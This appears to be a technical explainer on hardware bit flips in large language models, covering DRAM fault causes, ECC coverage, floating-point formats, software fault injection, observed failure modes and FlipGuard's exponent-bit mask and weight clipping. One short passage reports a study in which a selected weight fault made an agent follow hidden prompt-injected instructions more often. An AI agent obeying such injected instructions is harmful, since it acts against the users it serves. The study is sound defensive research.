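# Exponent-bit protection, range clipping and fault-aware fine-tuning against hardware bit flips in large language models

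## How bit flips happen and how a model's numbers are stored

A bit flip is a hardware fault that changes a stored or computed bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Computers store every number as a row of bits, so flipping a bit changes the number. If the hardware neither corrects nor reports the wrong value, engineers call this silent data corruption. A large language model consists almost entirely of stored numbers, often billions of them, and it reuses them to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in the text it generates. Most single flips have little effect on the output, but some can turn it into nonsense, depending on which bit of which number changes.

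Error-correcting memory catches many of these faults but not all, and some hardware lacks it. Several software defences therefore try to keep the model usable when a flip gets through. *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced FlipGuard, the defence that gives exponent-bit protection its name. FlipGuard protects the bit that can change a parameter's size the most, and it fine-tunes the model (trains it further) while random bit flips alter its parameters.

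### Where the flips come from

Language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose main memory is DRAM. A DRAM cell stores one bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the system has to keep refreshing every cell. For GDDR6, the memory on many workstation cards, it has to do this within 32 milliseconds, according to *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). *RowPress* (2023) lists three major causes of flips in DRAM: particle strikes, charge leakage, and read disturbance, in which accessing one part of the memory flips bits in another. Leakage failures and the best-known kind of read disturbance get worse as manufacturers shrink the cells.

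The particles that flip bits come mostly from cosmic radiation, whose neutrons reach the ground, and to a lesser degree from traces of radioactive material in chip packaging. A particle frees electric charge in the silicon. If this happens close enough to a sensitive point, the bit flips without damage to the circuit.

Accessing DRAM can flip bits without any outside influence, an effect called read disturbance. In its best-known form, RowHammer, a program repeatedly accesses one row of cells, which disturbs the physically neighbouring rows and flips bits in them. *Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023) looks back on the experiments that established RowHammer, in which more than 80% of the memory modules tested, from the three major vendors, were vulnerable. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) describes a disturbance that travels along the columns of the chip, so that a single active row can affect cells in up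 to 3,072 other rows. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) points out that the device-level mechanisms proposed so far do not explain everything researchers measure. Attackers can also provoke RowHammer deliberately and aim it at chosen data. FlipGuard treats such attacks as a separate problem and models random flips.

Bit flips can also occur in a processor's SRAM, a faster kind of memory on the chip itself, and in its arithmetic circuits. Operators lower the supply voltage to save energy, but Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* that this can considerably raise the error rate of both. They also list voltage noise and ageing devices as causes.

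### Transient and permanent faults

A transient fault, or soft error, corrupts a value without damaging the hardware, so the cell will hold the correct value once it is written back. A permanent fault is a hardware defect that makes the same cell keep failing.

Particle strikes clearly cause transient faults, but ageing is harder to classify. Wen and colleagues count it among the causes of soft errors, whereas *Analyzing a Two-Tier Disaggregated Memory Protection Scheme Based on Memory Replication* (2025) classifies wear-out and manufacturing defects as permanent faults and describes DRAM as increasingly prone to both. Faults caused by low voltage are also hard to classify. According to *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (2017), the usual schemes for running SRAM caches at low voltage handle only permanent faults and rely on knowing exactly which bits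 fail.

Knowing which cells are faulty makes a large practical difference, as an example from the same work shows. If 1.9 in every million bits of a cache are permanently faulty, only about 0.1% of the cache's lines (the blocks in which it stores data) contain a bad bit, and the system can simply disable those lines. If transient failures instead occur at that rate in every 20-millisecond interval, each time in different cells, almost every cell will fail at least once within a few hours, so disabling faulty lines would disable the whole cache. A defence against random transient flips therefore has to tolerate a flip in any cell rather than rely on a map of bad ones.

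### What error-correcting memory does

The standard hardware remedy is an error-correcting code (ECC), usually SEC-DED ("single error correction, double error detection"). The memory controller stores a few check bits with each word of data. Each check bit records whether a certain subset of the bits contains an even or odd number of ones, and the controller repeats these checks when it reads the word back. A single flipped bit causes a combination of mismatches that no other single flip would cause, so the controller can locate the bit and flip it back. Two flips cause a combination that matches no single flip, so the controller can report the word as corrupt but cannot repair it. Three or more flips can produce the same mismatches as one flip somewhere else, in which case the controller changes a correct bit and passes on the wrong data without a warning.

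Standard server memory stores 8 check bits for every 64 data bits, an overhead of 12.5%. Lin and colleagues, drawing on earlier analyses, report that workstation GPUs with GDDR6 appear to use 2 bytes for every 32 bytes of data, or 6.25%. On NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs, detecting an uncorrectable error aborts every running program, and the GPU stays unusable until someone resets it. For a company serving a model to users, this means an outage, which is still better than wrong answers that nobody notices.

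Coverage is patchy:

- Consumer cards mostly lack ECC. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Activating ECC error correction on RTX 2060 Super*, a research group reports that the driver refuses to switch it on, and a reply explains that consumer GeForce cards do not have it.
- A few top consumer models are exceptions. The RTX 3090 Ti and RTX 4090 let the user enable a software-managed form of ECC, but NVIDIA removed the option from the RTX 5090, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 departs from RTX 3090 Ti and RTX 4090*.
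- Workstation cards such as the A6000 support ECC, but systems leave it off by default. *GPUHammer* (2025) measured what switching it on costs: up to 12% of memory bandwidth and a slowdown of 3–10% in machine-learning applications, on top of about 6.5% of the memory.
- Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC built into the memory chips use it automatically, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* explains.

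A GPU with ECC in its main memory can still lack full protection elsewhere. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, give incomplete protection of on-chip resources as one reason for studying single bit flips. Memory ECC also cannot detect a wrong sum from an arithmetic unit, because the memory stores that wrong number correctly.

### Which of a model's numbers can be hit

Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay fixed while it is in use. Activations are the intermediate results that each layer computes from its input and passes to the next layer. The key-value (KV) cache stores certain intermediate results for all tokens so far, so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. Gradients exist only during training and give, for each parameter, the direction and strength of the change that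 would reduce the model's error.

How long a wrong value lasts depends on where it is stored, and even a transient fault can have a lasting effect. A model in use never rewrites its parameters, so a flipped parameter stays wrong until the operator reloads the model. An activation normally disappears after one pass through the network. In tasks with long answers, Huang and colleagues observe that if a corrupted activation neither changes the current token nor leaves a trace in the KV cache, the rest of the answer proceeds normally, whereas a corrupted weight disturbs every step that follows. An error in the KV cache persists for as long as the model uses that context. A gradient is short-lived, but training uses it to update the parameters, where the damage can persist.

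### Sign, exponent and mantissa

Most models store these numbers in a floating-point format, the binary counterpart of scientific notation. The format divides the bits into three fields. One sign bit S gives plus or minus. The exponent field E, a whole number, sets the order of magnitude. The mantissa M, a fraction from 0 up to but not including 1, supplies the digits. The value is

value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M), with bias = 2^(e−1) − 1,

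where e is the number of exponent bits. The bias is there because the exponent field itself cannot hold a negative number. In the 32-bit format FP32, e is 8 and the bias is 127, so a stored exponent of 127 stands for 2^0 and one of 120 for 2^−7. The lowest and highest exponent codes fall outside the formula: all zeros encode zero and extremely small numbers, all ones encode infinity and "not a number", the result of undefined operations.

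FlipGuard illustrates a bit flip with the parameter 6.293799, which is about 1.57345 × 2^2. Its stored exponent is 129, or 10000001 in binary. If the exponent bit worth 16 flips and the other 31 bits stay the same, the stored exponent becomes 145, or 10010001, and the parameter becomes 1.57345 × 2^18, roughly 412,470. The paper gives 412,468.5, and the small difference is presumably due to rounding.

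The leftmost bit of the exponent field, the top exponent bit, is 1 when a number's absolute value is at least 2 and 0 when it is smaller. The bit is worth 2^(e−1), one more than the bias, so E − bias is at least 1 when the bit is 1 and at most 0 otherwise. This holds in all three floating-point formats below, so if we know in advance that a number's absolute value is below 2, we also know that this bit should be 0.

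| Format | Total bits | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Bias | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 127 | about 3.40 × 10^38 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 127 | about 3.39 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 65,504 |
| INT8 | 8 | 1 | none | none (7 integer bits) | none | 127, times a scale factor |

BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 mantissa bits cut off, so it keeps FP32's range but loses precision. FP16 has more precision than BF16 but a smaller range, which also limits how much a flipped exponent bit can change a number. INT8 has no exponent. It stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a scale factor shared by a group of values. Converting numbers to a coarser format like this is called quantization. A bit flip in an INT8 value can change it by at most 128 steps of that scale, but the scale factor is usually a floating-point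 number, so it has exponent bits that can flip too.

Papers number the bits in two ways. Chen and colleagues count from the left, starting at 1, so the sign is bit 1 and the top exponent bit is bit 2. Huang and colleagues count from the right, starting at 0, so the top exponent bit is bit 14 in FP16 and bit 30 in FP32.

### Injecting faults in software

Waiting for natural flips would take too long, so researchers make their own. The basic operation is XOR ("exclusive or"), which compares two rows of bits and returns a 1 wherever they differ. The number 2^k, written in binary, has a single 1 at position k, counted from the right and starting at 0. Hence

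w̃ = w ⊕ 2^k

flips bit k of w and leaves the others alone, and a second application restores the original. The 6.293799 example corresponds to k = 27.

The operation has to act on the bit pattern of w, not its numerical value, but PyTorch, the software library that all these studies use, does not offer bitwise operations on floating-point numbers. In their tool LLMEI, Wen and colleagues get around this by reinterpreting the same 32 bits as an integer, without converting the value. They first generate an error map, an array with one entry for every bit of every parameter, in which a 1 marks a bit to flip. They then apply the whole map at once. They report that this makes injection more than 1,000 times faster than older tools that rely on external conversion libraries.

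LLMFI, a tool by Huang and colleagues, also controls when the fault occurs. It simulates a memory fault by corrupting a weight just before a layer uses it, and a computation fault by corrupting an activation just after a layer produces it. Each trial contains one flip by default. The model always picks the most likely next token, so any difference from the fault-free run comes from the fault rather than random sampling. The tool adds roughly 10–15% to the running time.

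Software fault injection is cheap and repeatable, and it lets researchers study cases they could not isolate with natural faults, such as a flip in only one particular bit. But the researchers choose where the faults strike and how often, so the results are only as realistic as those choices.

### Two units of error rate

The studies state the frequency of injected faults in different units, so their figures can easily be misread. Wen and colleagues use the per-bit error rate, which is the probability that any given bit flips. Chen and colleagues use the fraction of parameters affected, and FlipGuard's algorithm flips one random bit in each parameter it selects. Their "1%" therefore means that one parameter in a hundred contains one wrong bit.

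To convert, divide by the number of bits per parameter. For FP32,

0.01 / 32 = 0.0003125, or about 3.1 × 10^−4 per bit.

The same 1% of parameters corresponds to a per-bit error rate of 6.25 × 10^−4 for a 16-bit format and 1.25 × 10^−3 for INT8. At a per-bit error rate p, the share of FP32 parameters with at least one flip is 1 − (1 − p)^32, or about 32p when p is small.

Confusing the share of parameters hit with the probability that each bit flips leads to large errors. If every bit of an FP32 model flipped with a probability of 1%, about 27.5% of the parameters would contain at least one wrong bit. The distinction also matters when comparing studies. Chen and colleagues test FlipGuard with flips in 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10% of parameters, which for FP32 means per-bit rates from about 3.1 × 10^−5 to 3.1 × 10^−3. Wen and colleagues test per-bit rates from 10^−12 to 10^−4, a range they chose to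 cover both typical hardware and harsher conditions. FlipGuard's 1% setting is about three times the top of that range, and only its 0.1% setting falls inside it. In a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, the 1% setting flips 1.24 million bits at once.

Field studies of memory often report errors per bit per hour. Converting this to a per-bit error rate requires knowing how long the data was in memory.

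### Accuracy and perplexity

For tasks with a right answer, such as classification or multiple-choice questions, the studies report accuracy, the percentage of correct answers. Clean accuracy is accuracy without faults. A defence should be judged on both clean accuracy and accuracy under faults, because changing the parameters or restricting their range may make the model less capable even when the hardware works perfectly.

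For free text there is no single right answer, and the usual measure is perplexity. The model reads a text that people have written and assigns a probability to each actual next token. For a text of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_T) ).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 1, and a model that always spread its probability evenly over 40 tokens, including the correct one, would score 40. Chen and colleagues measured a perplexity of 40.45 for GPT-2 without faults on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity has no upper limit and depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens. A drop of ten points from 90 is a much smaller improvement than the same drop from 30, and neither can be compared with a change of ten percentage points in accuracy.

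## What a flipped bit does to a language model

The damage from a bit flip depends almost entirely on which bit flips. Suppose a fault strikes a weight of 0.05. This is an ordinary size for a weight in GPT-2, where Chen and colleagues found that about 90% of the parameters have absolute values between 1/256 and 1/4. Since 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2^−5, FP32 stores its exponent as 127 − 5 = 122, or 01111010 in binary.

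| Flipped bit | Stored exponent afterwards | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 122 | −0.05 |
| Exponent bit worth 128 (top) | 250 | about 1.7 × 10^37 |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | 58 | about 2.7 × 10^−21 |
| Exponent bit worth 32 | 90 | about 1.2 × 10^−11 |
| Exponent bit worth 16 | 106 | about 0.0000008 |
| Exponent bit worth 8 | 114 | about 0.0002 |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 126 | 0.8 |
| Exponent bit worth 2 | 120 | 0.0125 |
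| Exponent bit worth 1 | 123 | 0.1 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 122 | about 0.034 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 122 | 0.05, off by about 0.000000004 |

Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight, in the extreme case almost to zero. The model then loses one connection among millions or billions, which rarely matters. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges the weight, but here to at most 0.8 unless it is the top exponent bit. Only a flip of the top exponent bit can take a weight from below 2 to 2 or more, which is why FlipGuard's mask and clip target that bit.

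Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2^128 in FP32 and BF16. In FP16 the factor is only 2^16, or 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. But in all three formats, the flip turns a weight of exactly 1 into infinity and any other weight from 1 up to 2 into "not a number" (NaN). This is because it changes the exponent field to all ones (from 01111111 to 11111111 in FP32), which is reserved for infinity and NaN. Nearly every calculation that involves a NaN returns another NaN.

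### Which bits do the damage in experiments

Huang and colleagues ran three models (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Gemma-7B) in FP16 on thirteen tasks covering reasoning, multilingual questions, mathematics and code. In one experiment, they flipped bits in the activations while the model was reading its prompt, testing each bit position in turn. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Phi scored 62.79% when the flip hit bit 14, the top exponent bit, and between 80.46% and 92.89% when it hit any other position. Phi's clean accuracy in the main experiment was 84.00%, so the higher scores must be quite noisy, but noise of that size does not explain a 21-point drop.

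Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, ran GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models and flipped bits in the registers that individual GPU instructions read. Flips at bit 30, the top exponent bit of an FP32 number, produced a wrong output without a crash in 23.4% of GPT-2 runs and 24.2% of Llama 3.2 runs. The rate stayed below 1% for the twelve or so lowest bits. In one fault they traced, 0.2 became about 6.8 × 10^37, an increase by a factor of 2^128.

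But registers also hold memory addresses, and a wrong address often crashes the program. In tests by Chai and colleagues, 21.7% of runs with one random fault either crashed or produced a wrong output. With eight faults, 85.6% did, and crashes made up most of the increase. Protecting a model's weights cannot help when an address is corrupted.

The number format matters as much as the bit position. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, tested Qwen2.5-7B in three floating-point formats and found FP16 the most resilient and BF16 the least. Huang and colleagues report the same order, with FP32 in between and quantized integers more resilient than all three. FP16 is more resilient because its range is smaller. A flip of the top exponent bit does equal damage in BF16 and FP32, but a random flip hits that bit with probability 1/16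 in BF16 and 1/32 in FP32. FP32 loses this advantage if both formats have the same error rate per bit, because each weight has one top exponent bit in either format.

The same reasoning explains the effect of two bit flips in one weight. Phi's thirteen clean scores average 65.54. Huang and colleagues measured an average of 63.97 with one flip and 61.92 with two, so the loss grew from 1.57 to 3.62 points. Two flips are twice as likely as one to include bit 14, which would double the loss, and the measured loss is slightly more than double. If bit 14 caused all the damage from single flips, each flip of that bit would lower the average by about 25 points, close to the 21 points that Phi lost on BoolQ.

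### How one wrong number spreads

All these models are transformers. A transformer looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. The resulting vector then passes through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Both layers add their results to the vector. Normalization layers (LayerNorm in GPT-2) rescale the numbers along the way. At the end, an output head computes a score for every token in the vocabulary.

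Sun and colleagues traced how faults spread through a language model. A layer multiplies a matrix of activations, with one row per token, by a matrix of weights. One wrong weight corrupts a whole column of the result, so it affects every token, and the next layer mixes that column into all the others. One wrong activation affects only its own row until attention passes the error on to other tokens. In more than 13 million injections, weight faults did more harm than activation faults. The average loss was 2.28% of the fault-free performance. The worst was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two flips in one weight.

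Normalization can contain a huge value, but at a price. LayerNorm computes

yᵢ = gᵢ × (xᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's d entries, and g and b are learned parameters. If one entry X dwarfs the rest, σ is roughly |X|/√d. That entry then comes out at about √d before g and b are applied, and all the others at about 1/√d in size. For the smallest GPT-2, where d is 768, this means about 28 for the corrupted entry and 0.04 for the other 767. The enormous number is gone, and so is nearly everything the vector contained about its token.

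In FP32 the damage can be worse, because computing σ requires squaring the entries, and the square of anything above about 1.8 × 10^19 overflows to infinity. Dividing by an infinite σ gives zero, so the layer outputs b whatever the input was. Later blocks only add to the vector, so the corrupted entry stays in it and every later normalization overflows too. If the fault is in an activation, the model may lose one token and still be able to use the rest of the prompt, but a corrupted weight can cause this overflow for every token at once.

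The key-value cache is less sensitive than the weights. Huang and colleagues flipped bits in the cache and saw accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fall by only 0.23 points for DeepSeek and 0.78 for Phi. Flips in keys and flips in values had similar effects. The layer mattered more. Phi scored 82.50% with faults in layer 8 of the cache and 73.33% with faults in layer 9. Huang and colleagues suspect that some layers collect more of the context than others, but they did not test this.

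### How many flips are too many

A model with N parameters has N top exponent bits. At a per-bit error rate p, the expected number of flips among them is N × p, which reaches 1 when

p = 1/N.

If a single flip in a top exponent bit is enough to ruin the output, failures should start at a bit-flip rate of around 1/N, where N is the number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that rate is 1.25 × 10^−10, and the chance that no top exponent bit flips is about e^−1, or 37%.

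Experiments by Wen and colleagues test this estimate. They injected flips into the weights of code-generating models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for which 1/N runs from 10^−9 down to 1.25 × 10^−10. Up to a per-bit rate of 10^−9, most faulty answers were readable code or text with logical errors. Above that rate, all faulty answers consisted of malformed or repeated tokens. The estimate and the observed threshold agree to within about a factor of ten.

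This agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear. Wen and colleagues do not state which number format their models used, and they mention FP32 only as an example when describing their tool. The 1/N estimate holds for any floating-point format, but each flip would do far less damage in FP16 than in FP32 or BF16. Their figures also show how common each type of failure was among faulty answers, not the share of all answers that failed.

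Data from Sun and colleagues suggest that, in at least one model, a single flip in the top exponent bit of a weight ruins the text nearly every time. Two random flips in a 16-bit weight include that bit in 12.5% of cases, and these two-bit faults distorted 13.28% of outputs on GSM8K, making them repetitive or meaningless. Most of the distorted outputs occurred when one of the two highest bits had flipped, and flips confined to the mantissa never distorted an output. Falcon3-7B produced fewer distorted answers than Qwen2.5-7B, which Sun and colleagues tentatively link to the wider spread of its weights.

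The 1/N estimate also helps explain why two studies seem to disagree about model size. Sun and colleagues injected one fault per run regardless of size and found no clear relation between size and resilience in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues compared models at the same per-bit error rate, so a model with five times as many parameters received five times as many flips, and some of the larger models began to fail at lower error rates than smaller ones. Larger models may therefore be no more fragile per flip but still fail earlier on the same hardware.

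### What the failures look like

Wen and colleagues sort faulty answers into four types:

- token corruption, in which the output consists of malformed or endlessly repeated tokens;
- language drift, in which grammatical text switches between languages, such as English and Chinese;
- logical corruption, in which fluent text contains contradictions, wrong derivations or loops;
- premature termination, in which the model stops before it has finished its reasoning.

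On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, logical corruption was the main failure at low error rates. Language drift and premature termination also appeared at intermediate rates, and token corruption became the main failure at high rates. The code models went from logical corruption to token corruption with almost no intermediate stage.

At the lowest per-bit flip rate in the study, 10^−12, an 8-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format would contain 0.13 flipped bits on average, so most runs would have no fault. Most logical errors at that rate would therefore be ones the model makes without any flipped bits.

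Fluent but wrong answers do occur under real injections. On GSM8K, Sun and colleagues found that subtly wrong answers outnumbered distorted ones in every setting except Qwen2.5-7B with weight faults. In one example, the model wrote a minus sign instead of a plus sign in the second step of a calculation and carried the error through to a wrong result. Writing out the reasoning still helped on balance, because the model sometimes recovered from a wrong token before reaching the answer.

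An agent, a model that acts through software tools and sees the results, has further chances to recover. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), Rubey, Coalson and colleagues compared more than 2,400 fault-free agent runs with over 4,300 runs in which one weight had two flipped bits. They used three models with 27 to 30 billion parameters. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, the errors that stood out were malformed tool calls and "token storms", in which the model repeated one token until it reached its output limit. Token storms occurred in 1.3% to 11.3% of the faulty runs, depending on the model. No agent recovered from one, partly because the benchmark ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. However, agents still completed the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of the runs with a malformed tool call, typically after noticing that nothing had happened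 or checking the call against the tool's specification.

Qwen3.8-27B produced malformed calls in 61.4% of its faulty runs but token storms in only 1.3%. Most random flips are nearly harmless, so it would be surprising if the faults alone caused so many malformed calls. We cannot tell how much the flips contributed without the malformed-call rate for fault-free runs of the same model.

Faults also waste computing time. On HomeBench, in which the model issues commands to smart-home devices, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, while the average output grew by 51.3%. Across the three benchmarks, Rubey and colleagues measured 38.0% more output tokens, and runs with token storms accounted for 96.0% of the increase. An operator could detect many of these failures by watching for repetition. Faults also produced valid commands with a wrong number or recipient, which are much harder to detect.

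In the same study's security tests, the faults barely changed, on average, how often hidden instructions in the agent's data misled it. The researchers then picked one fault that had caused such a failure and reran the whole benchmark with it. The attackers' success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.0%, while the agent performed its ordinary tasks as well as before. Because the researchers chose this fault for its effect, the result shows that such flips exist, but not how common they are.

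### When and where a fault strikes

Huang and colleagues divide a run into three stages. In the prefill stage, the model processes the prompt and fills the key-value cache. In the first-token stage, it produces the first token of the answer, and in the decode stage it produces the rest. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on BoolQ fell from 83.71% to 79.47% when a computation fault occurred during the first-token stage, and to 82.81% when it occurred during prefill. Faults in the decode stage had no effect because the first token already contained the answer.

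Long answers give faults more chances to occur late in generation. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, weight faults lowered average accuracy from 42.43% to 38.23% when they occurred in the prefill stage, 37.43% in the first-token stage and 41.85% in the decode stage. Even late in an answer, some tokens mattered far more than others. In one GSM8K problem, faults at most steps had no effect, but faults at two steps lowered accuracy by up to 10%. One suggested explanation is that such steps produce the numbers on which the rest of the calculation depends.

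Researchers disagree about which blocks are most vulnerable to faults. Chen and colleagues injected flips into GPT-2's activations and found those near the input the most damaging, because the errors pass through all later layers. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy held steady for faults in the early and middle blocks and dropped for faults in the last three or four. In ARC tests on Phi, accuracy was 81.26–82.21% for faults in the first 29 blocks and 80.16–80.39% for faults in the last three.

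The number of faults probably explains much of this. Huang and colleagues flipped a single bit, and later blocks can dilute one error if enough of them remain. Chen and colleagues corrupted between 0.1% and 10% of the values at once, which leaves little correct information for the later blocks to use. The model also matters. Chai and colleagues injected only one fault per run, yet they found that the first layer of Llama3.2-3B was by far its most sensitive.

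Within a block, a layer's shape also affects how well it tolerates bit flips. Huang and colleagues compared the parts of the last block on BoolQ and found that the MLP's final layer was the least robust, with accuracies of 76.78%, 72.13% and 74.58% for the three models. This layer compresses a long vector into a short one, which concentrates the error. The MLP's first layer, which expands the vector, was the most robust.

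Studies disagree on whether mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs for each token, are more vulnerable to bit flips than ordinary models. Sun and colleagues found such a model slightly more vulnerable than a comparable ordinary one on multiple-choice tasks, whereas Huang and colleagues found theirs more robust against weight faults. A flip in an unused expert has no effect, but one in the router, the small layer that selects the experts, can redirect tokens throughout the model. When Sun and colleagues injected faults only into the router, the selection of experts changed in 78.6% of the trials.

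### Which component is the most fragile?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the embedding layer is the most sensitive part of a language model, but Wen and colleagues conclude that it is relatively robust. In Wen and colleagues' mathematics experiments, flips in attention and MLP weights changed the models' errors from logical mistakes to corrupted tokens at per-bit flip rates between 10^−10 and 10^−8. Flips in the output head did intermediate damage. When the flips were in the embedding table, the models still produced some correct answers at considerably higher flip rates.

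The disagreement starts with how researchers count flips. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-2 twice, once with flips in 1% of a component's parameters and once with a fixed number of flips per component. Their setup section names GPT-2 Medium, but the 124,439,808 parameters they report exactly match the smallest version, so the size of each component can be calculated from that version's published dimensions.

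| GPT-2 component | Parameters | Flips at 1% | MMLU accuracy, 1% of parameters hit | SST-2 accuracy, 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 39,383,808 | about 394,000 | 29.10% | 88.34% |
| Attention | 28,348,416 | about 283,000 | 31.32% | 90.45% |
| MLP | 56,669,184 | about 567,000 | 39.20% | 92.23% |
| LayerNorm | 38,400 | 384 | 43.10% | 89.43% |
| No faults | | | 45.17% | 92.73% |

MMLU consists of exam questions with four options, and SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. LayerNorm ranks second worst when each component receives 1,000 flips. It looks safest in the 1% test, but it received only 384 flips there, about a thousandth as many as the embedding layer. Its vulnerability is plausible because each LayerNorm parameter acts on every token. Random faults will seldom hit it, however, because it holds only about one in 3,200 of the model's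 parameters. Chai and colleagues rate LayerNorm as the most robust component, but they studied temporary errors in its calculations rather than errors in its stored parameters.

Layer size also explains part of the disagreement over embeddings. The embedding layer holds 32% of GPT-2's parameters but only about 12% of Llama3.2-3B's, based on the dimensions Chai and colleagues list. In the larger models of Wen and colleagues, the MLPs typically hold more than 60% of the parameters, so they receive most of the flips at a fixed per-bit rate. But size cannot explain all of the disagreement, because an output head has as many weights as the embedding table (one row per vocabulary entry) and still proved more sensitive.

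How the model uses the table probably matters more. It reads only the rows for tokens in the text, whereas it uses every row of the output head at every step. At a per-bit rate of 10^−7, the embedding table of a model like Llama3.2-3B would contain about 39 flipped top exponent bits, spread over 128,256 rows, and most texts would not use a damaged row. When Chen and colleagues injected faults into 1% of GPT-2's embedding parameters, about 12,300 top exponent bits should have flipped. That would damage roughly one row in five, and almost every sentence would use at least one of them. An embedding table may therefore be robust at low error rates but fragile at high ones.

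GPT-2 also uses its embedding table as its output head; its parameter count is too small to include a separate one. If the model produced its answers through that head, a flip in what Chen and colleagues call the "embedding layer" could cause the damage that Wen and colleagues attribute to two different components. The FlipGuard paper does not describe how GPT-2 produced its answers, and a separate classifier for SST-2 would remove this effect.

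Differences between the tasks explain less. A long mathematical answer uses more rows of the embedding table than a film review does, so embeddings should have looked worse in Wen and colleagues' experiments, but they looked better.

None of this explains the results of the fixed-count test. One thousand random flips in FP32 weights should include about 31 top exponent bits. In the embedding table, these would damage at most 31 of some 51,000 rows, so few sentences should be affected. In the MLPs, they would create weights of around 10^37 that are used for every sentence, and accuracy should fall to about 50%, which is chance level. Chen and colleagues report the reverse order, with 92.23% for the MLPs. Perhaps their injection hit the top exponent bit less often than a uniform choice would, or something in the software limited the extreme values. The differences are also small. The clean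 SST-2 score has a spread of ±1.46 points in their main results, which is more than the gap between embedding and LayerNorm.

The evidence that embeddings are the most vulnerable component therefore comes mainly from one small model at very high error rates. At the lower rates that Wen and colleagues tested, protecting the attention and MLP weights is more urgent, and these weights also make up most of a large model.

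## Protecting the top exponent bit

If every weight in a model is below 2 in absolute value, the correct value of the top exponent bit is always 0, so repairing it takes no check bits or backup copy. FlipGuard's exponent-bit protection therefore clips every weight to below 2 in absolute value, then uses a mask to reset the bit to 0.

### The mask

The mask combines two bitwise operations. AND compares two rows of bits and returns a 1 only where both have a 1. NOT turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. For a weight w stored in N bits, the protected weight is

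ŵ = w AND NOT 2^(N−2).

The number 2^(N−2) has a single 1, at the position of the top exponent bit. NOT turns this into a mask with a 0 at that position and 1s everywhere else, so the AND clears the top exponent bit and leaves the other bits unchanged. If a fault has changed the exponent field of 0.05 from 01111010 to 11111010, the mask restores the original field and therefore the exact value 0.05. The mask doesn't change healthy weights, so there is no need to identify the faulty ones first.

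Chen and colleagues omit the NOT from their printed formula. As written, the formula keeps the top exponent bit and clears the other 31, which turns every weight below 2 into 0 and every larger one into exactly 2. A model with such weights could not produce the paper's accuracy figures, so the omission is presumably a misprint.

### Why the weights need clipping first

The mask damages any weight whose correct value is 2 or more. The example weight from the FlipGuard paper, 6.293799, has the stored exponent 10000001. Clearing the first bit leaves 00000001, and the weight becomes 1.57345 × 2^−126, or about 1.8 × 10^−38, which is effectively zero.

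Few weights are that large. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikitext-103, Chen and colleagues counted 1,445 parameters above 2 among 124,439,808, about one in 86,000. Only another 0.248% were between 1/2 and 2. They do not report which layers contain the 1,445, but if many belong to LayerNorm, whose parameters act on every token, deleting them could do disproportionate harm.

FlipGuard therefore clips the weights during fine-tuning to the interval from −τ to τ, with

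τ = 2 − 2^−m,

where m is the number of mantissa bits (Chen and colleagues write M). In FP32, m is 23 and τ is about 1.99999988, the largest number below 2 that the format can represent. The weight of 6.293799 becomes 1.99999988. That is still far off, but it keeps its sign and a substantial size, and the other weights can adjust to the change as fine-tuning continues. Weight clipping can also act as a regulariser, which is a separate effect.

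The paper introduces the clip as an alternative to the mask, and the last step of its algorithm, labelled as mask and clip, contains only the formula for the clip. Clipping prepares the weights for the mask but cannot replace it once a fault has occurred. If a flip turns 0.05 into 1.7 × 10^37, the mask restores 0.05, but clipping gives 1.99999988, which is forty times the original value. If a flip turns 1.5 into NaN, the mask restores 1.5, but PyTorch's clipping function returns NaN.

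### How far a weight can still move

If the top exponent bit is held at 0, the absolute value of the weight stays below 2 no matter how many of its other bits flip. The original absolute value was also below 2, so the flips change the weight by less than 4.

This also limits the error in a layer's output. The layer adds up products of weights wᵢ and activations xᵢ. If faults hit a set F of the weights, the sum changes by less than

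4 × Σ |xᵢ|, summed over the weights in F.

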